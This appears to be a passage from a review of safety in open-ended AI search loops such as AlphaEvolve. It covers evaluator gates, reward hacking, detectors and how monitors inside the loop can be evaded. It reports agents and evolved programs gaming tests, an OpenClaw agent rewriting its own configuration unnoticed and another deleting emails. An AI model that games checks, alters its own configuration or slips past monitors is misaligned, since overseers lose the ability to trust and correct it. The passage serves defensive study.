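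Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and the timescale. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts, who can learn from its games and still lose to its new strategies. It would not be open-ended for someone who already knew perfect play. AdA, an agent that trains on 25 billion variants of simulated tasks, produces little that is new after about a month.

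The oversight problem follows from the novelty condition. If a reviewer approves a system after studying t artifacts and then stops learning, the system will always later produce something harder for the reviewer to predict. An observer can never predict such a system completely, and a single review becomes less reliable as the search continues.

How much poorer is another matter. All three of these invented loss functions satisfy both conditions:

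| loss(t, T) | Error on artifact 100 after studying the first 10 | Error on artifact 100 after studying the first 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − t/T | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| T − t | 90 | 1 |
| T (T − t) | 9,000 | 100 |

For an observer who keeps up, the error on the next artifact shrinks towards zero in the first case, stays at 1 in the second and grows without limit in the third. Under the definition, approval therefore cannot be permanent, but continuous oversight may work well or fail completely. Hughes and colleagues add that when people can no longer understand a system's products, the system stops being open-ended for them, because it is no longer learnable. They conclude that helping observers follow the search is part of making it useful.

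An observer may also know that an artifact is safe without being able to predict what it will do. Observers can't reliably predict AlphaGo's next move in a game of Go, but they know it will be legal. Unpredictability is a safety problem when the harmful properties are among the unpredictable ones.

### Control against creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) wrote the first paper devoted to the safety of open-ended search, a position paper titled *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They argue that designers have less control over this kind of search because they influence the results so indirectly. A designer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but one who hopes that intelligence will emerge in a simulated world might reward survival, which is only a guess about what leads to intelligence. The agents that emerge may then develop aims of their own, much as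 humans evolved through selection for reproduction but some use birth control.

Many safety researchers would count such a gap between the reward and the agent's aims as a failure. Ecoffet and colleagues think it may sometimes be desirable, since much of what people value, such as justice and art, goes beyond reproduction. This is not very reassuring, because an agent that departs from its incentives could depart in any direction. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that there are strong philosophical arguments that a highly capable agent could pursue a worthless goal.

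Ecoffet and colleagues draw their evidence about control mainly from biology, and it is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads damaged the ecosystem and left the pest alone. They make few confident recommendations and propose experiments instead. In one, researchers would copy a search partway through, continue the copies with different random numbers, and measure how far the results diverge. Another would directly test whether designers can steer a search away from danger without stopping it, by requiring a MAP-Elites search to fill certain cells of its grid without ever producing a high-scoring candidate in forbidden ones.

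Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue more strongly for doing safety work first in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, which is also a position paper without experiments. They argue that with a fixed reward, people can at least expect high-reward behaviour, whereas they have no such guide to what open-ended search will produce. A safety test passed by current artifacts may not apply to later ones, and small early changes can have such large effects that nobody can trace a result to its cause. They also argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse.

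The warning about old safety tests is sound, although Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't follow from the definition of open-endedness alone, because the definition contains no measure of alignment. The benefit of a fixed reward is smaller than it seems. Sakana's score made it likely that the evolved kernels would appear fast, but it didn't indicate that some would cheat. Sheth and colleagues assert the triangle without deriving it, and it is probably too strict, since running candidates on an isolated machine can make a search safer without making it much slower or less novel.

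Their real-world cases also only loosely resemble open-ended search. In one, a personal assistant called OpenClaw deleted emails after its software shortened its working memory and dropped an instruction to ask first. This was a serious failure, but the agent was carrying out an ordinary task. In a second, more relevant report, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

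### Does diversity protect against a flawed score?

Open-ended methods arguably also make a search safer. A loop that keeps many kinds of candidate puts less pressure on any one flawed score, and it leaves people with alternatives if the top candidate turns out to have exploited the score. If a kernel that exploited the score to show a speedup of 50 appeared in the grid above, it would take over one cell and legitimate kernels would survive in the others, whereas a loop that kept only the top scorer would lose them all.

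But the cheat can also have children. Suppose a grid has N full cells, an exploit beats every honest candidate, and each child of a cheating parent inherits the exploit and lands in a random cell. If one cell contains the exploit at the start, the average number of new candidates before it has taken over the whole grid is

```
2N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1))
```

For 100 cells this is about 1,035, which is a modest run. The grid delays the takeover but gives lasting protection only if the exploit doesn't work for some kinds of candidate. The choice of axes therefore matters. An engineer who suspected that kernels were calling PyTorch could make PyTorch calls one of the axes, which would keep those kernels in their own part of the grid.

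Diversity can help an exploit develop. An archive that stores candidates for being different may keep a half-finished exploit that an ordinary loop would drop, and later candidates can build on it just as they can build on a partial version of an honest solution.

Search without a fixed objective still needs a scorer to decide what counts as new or interesting. Hughes and colleagues note that agents rewarded for unpredictability can get stuck watching random noise, such as television static. This is specification gaming with novelty as the proxy score. A language model that judges interestingness has the same weaknesses as any other model used as a judge, and a proposer could learn to describe trivial tasks in impressive terms. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses evolutionary algorithms to find ways to automatically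 score how interesting mathematical objects are, so the judge is itself produced by a search.

None of these papers measures how often candidates game a judge of interestingness, or whether a grid reduces gaming. The second question would be easy to study. On a benchmark with a known loophole, researchers could run MAP-Elites and a loop that keeps only the top scorers, then count the remaining candidates in each that don't exploit the loophole.

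### An arms race in a sandbox

Competition can keep a search going without a fixed goal, because each improvement by one side gives the other a new problem to solve. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this effect in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to make the others crash. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions and its own.

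GPT-4.1 mini wrote and mutated the warriors. Each round used MAP-Elites to evolve a warrior that could beat the winners of earlier rounds, then added the new winner to the list of opponents. The grid's two axes were the number of processes a warrior started and the amount of memory it used.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1% of them, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9%. Most had overfitted to their one training opponent. Best-of-8 sampling produced warriors that together beat 22.1%, but eight samples are far fewer than 1,000 steps, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from selection.

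The arms race produced more general warriors. Over 96 runs, later winners did better against human-written warriors they had not met during the search, and one evolved warrior beat about 80% of them. Winners from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against each opponent, though their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and visible only across many runs, but it is some of the first evidence on the question Ecoffet and colleagues raised about how far results diverge. It suggests that the behaviour an arms race produces can be more predictable than the code.

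When each new warrior had to beat only the previous winner, the search often produced cycles in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Using up to ten earlier winners as opponents cut the number of these cycles by 77%. Because a search can cycle, beating the previous generation doesn't establish progress, and a developer needs a fixed set of outside opponents to measure it.

The best warriors tended to start many processes, all of which an opponent has to stop. This shows that when programs lose by being stopped, an arms race favours those that are hard to stop. It is not evidence that programs develop a drive to survive unprompted, because the score rewarded outliving opponents.

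Replacing the grid with a single cell made the search perform worse, especially in later rounds, so diversity helped with the task. The experiment did not measure gaming. The race was also not endless, because each new winner made up a smaller share of a growing list of opponents and so changed the challenge less.

The warriors can't run outside the simulator because their language works only on its virtual machine. Kumar and colleagues suggest using the same algorithm to find real software exploits or to design drugs and viruses. In those cases, the sandbox would protect people only during the search, because the results would have to work outside it to be useful or dangerous.

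### Research without a coordinator

*The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) introduced an environment in which several AI agents do research together. The agents run on models from different companies and publish papers for one another to read. They choose their own directions, and no central program assigns the work.

In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, Wesley (2026) tested Station on 12 problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue and two further case studies. Station produced new results on five problems. One result was a set of new arrangements of 604 spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had reached 593, and other AI agents had already reached 604 by May. Station's agents also wrote theorems explaining why their constructions work, which makes the results easier to check and build on than a list of coordinates alone.

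These problems have exact measures of success, so Station had an objective even though it had no coordinator. *PhysStation*, a 2026 proposal for a physics version, makes the related criticism that most such systems still test ideas by comparing scores, which is not enough in a field where formal laws limit what is possible.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) removed the score and gave six agents the main question from a recent machine-learning paper, with the paper's findings hidden and web access turned off. Before the runs, they divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items. Afterwards, they counted how many of these items the final reports recovered with evidence. They compared Station with two centrally organised systems, giving all three similar amounts of experiment time.

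| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, range over three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing agent make plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do language models' outputs have a simple structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks remember and forget? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The models may have seen the first paper in training, since it appeared at a 2025 conference. But the other systems used similar models and recovered far less of it, so memory is unlikely to explain Station's lead. GPT-5.5 wrote Station's final reports and also graded them, which could have inflated the results. However, experts who graded reports without knowing which system had produced them largely agreed with its grades.

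Du and Chung were concerned that agents without a score would drift towards easy questions and then justify them as important. Something close to this happened in the third task. The agents had no score to optimise, but they could measure the networks' memory performance and to some extent treated it as one. They often worked on improving it and paid less attention to how the networks forget, which was part of the question.

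The researchers added two safeguards against drift. A supervisor agent, which could not run experiments or publish, held the others to the research plans they had proposed and rarely let them switch. Every 50 turns, the agents had to stop and consider whether human researchers would find their work important. Removing both safeguards lowered the result on the first task from 75.8% to 57.9%. That is still about three times the best competing result, so most of Station's advantage must come from something else. We can't tell from this experiment which safeguard helped more. A rule against switching could also keep agents on a bad idea.

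Even with the safeguards, the agents spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers found uninteresting or unpromising. This is the best measured support for Sheth and colleagues' warning that an AI system's sense of what is interesting may differ from people's. The problem in this case was wasted work, and the study did not test whether agents also drift towards harmful research.

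Station is less troubling on traceability because both studies released the agents' full dialogues, so a reader can look up when an idea first appeared and which agents took it up. Finding what caused the idea is harder, because it would require changing an earlier step and rerunning the agents, which might then diverge for unrelated reasons.

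## How such loops can be monitored

Released logs like Station's let people trace a problem after a search has ended. Developers can also check each candidate before it becomes a parent, and many of these checks take little compute. Google publishes guidance on these checks for AlphaEvolve customers, who have to write their own evaluators.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes three gates that a candidate goes through in order:

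1. Validation inspects the source code without running its main logic. A candidate with a syntax error or a security violation gets a huge fixed penalty, such as −1,000,000,000,000, and goes no further.
2. Verification runs the candidate in an isolated environment and counts how many correctness tests it passes.
3. Evaluation measures what the customer wants to improve, such as speed or memory use.

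The evaluator sends AlphaEvolve the scores and notes on any failures, and those notes go into later prompts. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists three risks for people who write such evaluators.

| Risk | Google's remedy |
|---|---|
| The search raises one part of a combined score and neglects the rest | Lower that part's weight, after two or three trial runs |
| The search accepts a penalty because breaking the rule earns more | Raise the penalty, and write in the task description that such solutions are invalid |
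| The search exploits the evaluator, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data | Fix the random seeds, and check winners on held-out data |

The KernelBench bug is a good test case for these gates. It could let a kernel that computed only part of its result pass, because the correct answer was still in memory.

### Before the candidate runs

Google recommends parsing each candidate into a syntax tree, which shows every operation in the code, and rejecting any that use certain Python features. The list includes eval and exec, which run text as code, and getattr and setattr, which can access other parts of a program. It omits open, Python's built-in function for reading files, so a separate safeguard has to stop candidates from reading stored answers. A list of permitted libraries would be stricter than a list of forbidden names. The partial kernel would pass either check because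 it only does ordinary arithmetic.

A second check compares the code outside the editable block with the original. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of evolutionary search on computer-systems problems, reports that gaming was more frequent and harder to spot when the language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. In one case, the model deleted the variable that held a GPU's memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In another, a program for sending data between cloud regions left out some of the data and so appeared to cut costs by 90%.

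Freezing the surrounding code, as *EvoRank* (2026) does in a search for better ranking software, prevents exploits of this kind, but not exploits within the code that the search is allowed to change. One candidate in the systems study had to spread work evenly across the specialised parts of a language model, called experts. It achieved a good balance by giving 97% of them no weight. The researchers then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy.

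Developers can also test the evaluator before the search begins. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* advises running the evaluator on deliberately broken programs to confirm that it gives them very low scores. It would make sense to add known cheats, such as a program that returns an empty list or one that returns whatever is already in memory. The second cheat could have exposed the KernelBench bug before anyone trained or evolved a kernel.

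### While the evaluator scores it

Isolation is the main safeguard at this stage. If the evaluator ran the partial kernel in a separate process with no access to the reference answer, the kernel would return an incomplete result and fail. Isolation also limits the damage losing candidates can do, because a program can delete files during its test even if it gets the lowest score in the run.

Google suggests running each candidate twice on the same input and requiring identical output. This catches programs that output random guesses that are sometimes correct, but it also rejects legitimate programs that use randomness. The partial kernel would probably pass, because it would find the answer in memory both times.

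Timing can expose programs that skip the required work. Google's rule of thumb is that a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer. For kernels, developers can calculate the minimum time the hardware needs for the arithmetic, as the revised KernelBench does, and reject anything faster. A kernel that skips only a little of the work could still take longer than that minimum and pass.

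The guidance also recommends keeping the scoring code in a file that the language model cannot see. This makes deliberate exploits harder, but agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments defeated a check it could not see. The notes on failures can also reveal part of the hidden file's contents to the model, for example when an error message quotes the expected output.

Withholding some of this detail does not necessarily make the search worse. *Let the Barbarians In* compared three levels of feedback on a problem about scheduling jobs on cheap cloud computers that can become unavailable at any time. Candidates cut costs by 7.7% when the model received only the overall cost, by 13.0% when it also received the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it received a full breakdown. This result comes from a single problem, but it fits the researchers' view that too much detail encourages overfitting.

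### The trouble with fixed random seeds

A seed is the number from which a computer generates a repeatable sequence of random numbers. With a fixed seed, the evaluator tests every candidate on the same simulated traffic or random inputs, so a rerun gives the same score. This makes comparisons fair and faults easier to reproduce. Google lists fixed seeds as a defence against exploiting the evaluator, but they also let the search fit candidates to those particular inputs.

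Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good, and the choice of seed shifts each candidate's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. On one fixed seed, the best candidate will appear about 6.5 points better than average. Rerunning it on that seed gives the same score, which may look like confirmation. On new seeds, its advantage averages zero. Averaging each score over 25 seeds would reduce the false advantage to about 1.3 points but require 25 times as many evaluations.

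Fixed seeds can also defeat the check for identical output. If the evaluator resets the seed before each run, a program that guesses at random will make the same guesses twice and pass. A candidate that can learn the seed may be able to regenerate the test inputs and store the answers. Ofria's digital organisms exploited a similar weakness in their test environment.

A better arrangement is to use the same seeds for all candidates within a round, change them between rounds and rescore the survivors. The comparisons remain fair, and a parent that won through a lucky seed loses its advantage in the next round. Google's other remedy, checking winners on held-out data, also works if the check uses new seeds.

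### Rejecting instead of subtracting points

Google Cloud's guidance conflicts on how to treat incorrect candidates. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, even for hard constraints, because a program that passes four tests out of five is closer to correct than one that passes none. *Quantify the optimization target* says to keep correctness as a hard gate, which it calls "the primary defense against the agent gaming your metric".

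The three-number sorting task shows how penalties can go wrong. Suppose each program scores 10 points minus its number of instructions, minus a penalty of w times the share of orderings it fails to sort.

| Program | Orderings it fails | Score, w = 2 | Score, w = 3.3 | Score, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no instructions | 5 of 6 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| A | 4 of 6 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| AB | 2 of 6 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
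| ABA | none | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

With a penalty of 2, every wrong program beats the correct one, ABA. At 3.3, ABA beats A and AB but still loses to the empty program. It wins only when the penalty is above 3.6. The engineer can calculate this threshold here because there are so few programs. When an exploit can produce a reported speedup of 50 or a score in the billions, no one can be sure in advance that a penalty is large enough.

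A score can have a hard gate and still give partial credit:

```
if any test fails:    score = share of tests passed − 1     (below 0)
if all tests pass:    score = performance                   (above 0)
```

A candidate that passes four out of five tests scores −0.2, which is above −1 but below any correct program. Google's three gates work similarly if only correct candidates reach the third. Because this rule still lets failed candidates become parents, it preserves partial exploits as well as partial solutions.

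### Held-out tests and second scorers

The partial kernel would also pass held-out tests, because the same evaluator would still leave the correct answer in memory on new inputs. A different scorer would be more likely to catch it, such as one that uses the kernel to train a whole model, as in Weco's experiments.

Wahi makes this distinction more generally. New inputs scored by the same judge can expose memorised cases but may miss a shortcut that works on everything the judge reads. A second judge can expose that shortcut but may miss the memorisation if it scores the same inputs. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), the forerunner of the systems study, recommends combining measures of correctness, efficiency and robustness, and using tests designed to break the candidate. It describes programs that skipped one stage of the evaluation and got high scores without doing the full task.

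Google warns against using a language model's rubric directly as the score, because it is slow, noisy and easy to game. It recommends that an expert compare pairs of outputs and that the customer fit a fixed formula to the expert's choices. This removes random variation from the score, but the search can still exploit the formula, just as optimization exploited the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

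Canaries, which are cases deliberately given a wrong official answer, can detect leaked answers. An agent doing the task honestly should fail them. An authoring mistake once exposed a leak in Wahi's loops in the same way. If honest agents pass each canary 5% of the time by chance, only about 1% of them will pass three or more out of ten, while an agent that copies the leaked answers will pass all ten.

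Canary results should stay out of the score, because penalising candidates for passing canaries would favour those that copy every answer except the canaries'. Wahi also warns that a pass is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating, because the case may be ambiguous or the evaluator may have a bug.

### How well detectors work

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several ways of detecting gaming. They gave coding agents ten minutes for each of 154 hard programming-contest problems and let them read and edit the visible tests and the script that ran them. They held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and had language models read the finished programs and judge whether the agents had solved the problems honestly.

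GPT-5 did well as a judge for detecting gaming. On 290 submissions to problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known cases. When problems with faulty tests were included, it missed 2 of 12 known cases and had a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Held-out tests were less useful. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven had gamed the tests, three used a shortcut that did not solve the general problem, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test, because the held-out tests were a random sample from the same incomplete set. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little to a good judge.

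There are few real cases, and people reviewed the flagged programs but only some of the others, so the results probably don't count cases that every method missed. The programs were also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite other work in which judges did much worse on larger software projects.

Held-out tests probably matter more in a long search. An agent that cheats within ten minutes has to do something recognisable, such as writing expected answers into its program. Thousands of rounds of selection can fit a program to the visible tests through many small changes that each look reasonable. A judge also has nothing to find in the code of a program that wins through a lucky seed. Weco's kernel experiments, where gaming increased with longer search, fit this view. Long searches can also produce programs too large for a judge to read carefully.

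*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested a detector inside an evolutionary loop. The task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. After each candidate was scored, a small language model read its code, and the loop barred flagged candidates from becoming parents. With GPT-5.2-Codex as the proposer, the detector flagged 7.8% of candidates in one setting and 16.6% in another. With the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, it flagged none. Without the detector, GPT-5.2-Codex's top scores exceeded ten billion.

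A little geometry is enough to rule out such scores. The circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, so π Σr² is at most 1. By a standard inequality,

```
Σ r  ≤  √(26 × Σ r²)  ≤  √(26/π)  ≈  2.88
```

The researchers excluded scores above 3 from the runs without a detector. The best remaining score was 2.63599, the same as the best score with the detector on. In this experiment, which had two runs per setting, a one-line limit on scores gave as good a final result as having a model read every program. But the limit would miss a subtler cheat, such as circles that overlap by just less than the evaluator's rounding tolerance.

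The reported results include no human check of the flags, so the detector's false-alarm rate is unknown. The finding that stronger models game more often comes from two models and one task, but AlphaEvolve users have some reason to take it seriously because Google has changed the default proposer three times since June 2026. Existing experiments keep their original model, but new experiments use the current default unless the customer chooses another. A customer who has tested an evaluator against one model should test it again before switching to another.

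### When a monitor becomes part of the score

If a detector bars candidates from becoming parents, the loop in effect searches for candidates that score well and pass the detector. Suppose a detector recognises nine out of ten kinds of exploit, and a run produces all ten, each scoring higher than any candidate without an exploit. If the loop rejects every candidate the detector flags, the winner will use the tenth kind, which the detector misses. If the detector is kept outside the loop and checks only the winner, and each kind is equally likely to score highest, it has a 90% chance of catching the exploit.

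In most of those cases, the outside monitor leaves the developer without a usable program, whereas the inside monitor gives the search a chance to find one that doesn't cheat. A sensible compromise is to use one monitor inside the loop and another outside it, preferably one that works differently, since two language models with similar training are likely to miss the same things. If the inside monitor is a model that reads code, for example, the outside one could be a test in real use.

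The developer needs to decide in advance what to do when the outside monitor finds a problem. If the developer goes down the ranking until a candidate passes, the monitor becomes a selection rule too. This resembles filtering if there are only a few rejections at the end, but thousands of rejections during the search resemble training against the monitor. Fixing the scorer and restarting the search avoids this, but each fix can lead to new exploits. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a pattern in which systems tend to follow a fix by gaming something developers were not yet measuring.

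*hacktrace* (2026) studies whether a monitor gets worse under this pressure when a code-writing model is trained with the monitor's output as a penalty. It tracks how well the monitor detects gaming as the model changes, how much the monitoring costs, and whether the model keeps producing honest, correct solutions. Developers could record the same three things for an evolutionary loop.

Wahi's survey of defences covers gradient training, selection and evolved prompts, and many of the defences have a counterpart in each. This is a condensed version:

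| Purpose | Training weights | Selecting outputs | Evolving prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid relying on one scorer | several reward models | combined scores | a panel of judges |
| Allow for uncertain scores | penalise uncertain rewards | use cautious estimates | send doubtful cases to a person |
| Limit optimisation | KL penalty, early stopping | fewer samples, softer selection | limits on edits and rounds |
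| Enforce requirements | constraints during training | discard invalid outputs | check edits and their results |
| Keep independent evidence | protected test data | reserved inputs and scorers | frozen tests, restricted feedback |
| Watch for leaks | tests for memorised data | inspect suspicious winners | canaries, reading the prompt |

Defences in the same row give different protection. A KL penalty directly limits changes in a model's behaviour, whereas a limit on edits only restricts changes to the text. A short edit can change behaviour a great deal, as the prompt about honey and dolphins did, and many small edits can add up to a large one.

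### Watching the whole run

AlphaEvolve stores every candidate's source code and scores, along with links to its parents. For systems that keep improving themselves, Gong and colleagues distinguish four things developers can assess from such records.

| What to assess | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | How risky is this version? | share of test tasks in which an agent bypasses a permission check |
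| Update | Did the latest change make it riskier? | parent and child compared with the same evaluator |
| Trajectory | Is risk building up over many versions? | highest rate so far, and time taken to recover |
| Lineage | Where has a fault spread? | number of affected descendants, and how many generations it has reached |

Checking updates one at a time can miss a gradual decline in safety. Suppose an agent bypasses permission checks in 5% of tasks and each update adds 0.2 percentage points. A test with 400 tasks has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it can't detect a single such change. After 50 updates the rate is 15%, which the same test would easily detect. Developers therefore need to compare the latest version with the original as well as with its parent.

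Developers can also monitor for sudden jumps in the score. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* advises pausing a run that has made no clear progress after about 1,550 candidates, but has no rule for suspiciously fast progress. A developer could have the loop pause when a score exceeds a known limit, or when one edit raises the score far more than any earlier edit did. The developer could then rescore the candidate on fresh inputs and read the edit. Many jumps will be genuine, because progress in these searches is uneven. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the typical run as a large gain followed by a long flat stretch.

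Gaming that causes no sudden jump in scores may still show up as a growing gap between visible and hidden scores. The gap is noisy when the hidden test is small. With 100 hidden questions and a pass rate of 80%, the hidden score has a standard error of 4 points, so a 5-point gap at one checkpoint is weak evidence of gaming. A gap that widens from one checkpoint to the next is stronger evidence.

The hidden test also becomes less reliable if the developer uses it to decide when to stop. Choosing the best of ten equally good checkpoints would inflate the hidden score by about 6 points if the errors in their scores were independent. AIDE²'s hidden grade has a similar weakness. Developers can avoid this problem by reserving a final test that they use only once.

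Customers can pause or stop an AlphaEvolve run, but correcting a candidate's score is harder. The service accepts a score only while the candidate is under evaluation. A customer who later discovers that a candidate exploited the evaluator cannot submit a lower score, so that candidate may keep producing children. The cleanest remedy is to repair the evaluator and start a new experiment from the last ancestor known to be sound.

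Rolling back an agent that keeps memories or skills takes more work, because later versions may have copied the fault into other parts. Gong and colleagues recommend isolating the affected descendants, testing them again, and letting adaptation continue after the repair to see whether the fault comes back.

### The cost of review

AlphaEvolve allows up to 100,000 candidates in one experiment, far more than people can read. Suppose a run produces 10,000 candidates, of which 50 game the scorer, and a detector misses one in six of those 50. Gabor and colleagues measured a 1% false-alarm rate with GPT-5 as the judge, and report that METR found a rate of 4.6% on more complex tasks. The table assumes a person needs 15 minutes to check each flag.

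| False-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 100 | 30% | 35 hours |
| 4.6% | 42 | 458 | 8% | 125 hours |

Auditing only the winner's ancestors takes much less work. If there are 30, a person can read every edit in less than eight hours without a detector. Winners in Pelleriti and colleagues' short runs typically had far fewer ancestors, so 30 is plausible for a longer search.

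An ancestor-only audit has several gaps. The prompt often includes programs besides the parent, so a candidate can take an idea from a program that isn't its ancestor. If each prompt includes three other programs, including them expands an audit of 30 ancestors to as many as 120 programs, before counting the ancestors of the other 90. Reading edits also won't reveal a fault that was already in the seed. The audit also misses anything that losing candidates did while they ran, as well as candidates that remain in the archive and could become parents in a later search.

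Rejected candidates also help to show whether selection itself is favouring risk. Gong and colleagues propose a simple measure:

```
shift due to selection  =  average risk of selected candidates − average risk of all proposed candidates
```

In their example, two candidates take harmful actions in 10% and 30% of tests, an average of 20%. A loop that always selects the second candidate raises the risk 10 percentage points above that average. Calculating this increase is impossible if the loop has deleted the candidates it rejected.

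A reasonable plan is to read all of the winner's ancestors and the programs that contributed to them, check every large jump in score, and read a random sample of the rest. Finding no gaming in 300 randomly chosen candidates would give 95% confidence that the overall rate is below about 1%. Reading that many would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each, so reviewers may have to settle for a smaller sample when the program is low-risk, such as a demand forecast.

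### Who has to run the checks

Most of these safeguards are voluntary. Google makes customers responsible for the evaluator's security and access controls, but it also runs its own safety filter, which can drop a candidate without notifying the customer. The filter screens for sensitive content. If it drops candidates the customer wanted, Google advises removing security-related phrases from the task description and shortening error messages. That may be reasonable for false alarms, but a customer who isn't notified can't easily tell whether a drop was a false alarm.

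Gong and colleagues recommend limits on what a system may change, tests before it adopts a change, approval by someone other than the proposer, and records that make recovery possible. They present these as principles for developers and, in their discussion of governance, cite no law or company safety policy that requires them for evolutionary loops. Broader AI rules may still apply to the systems these loops produce.

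Published research suggests that developers monitor such loops unevenly when monitoring is voluntary. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that evolve their own code or settings for recommendation and ranking. The audit found no system whose developers had compared its results with those of a random search on the same budget, or reported how much its results varied across repeated runs on a sealed test set.
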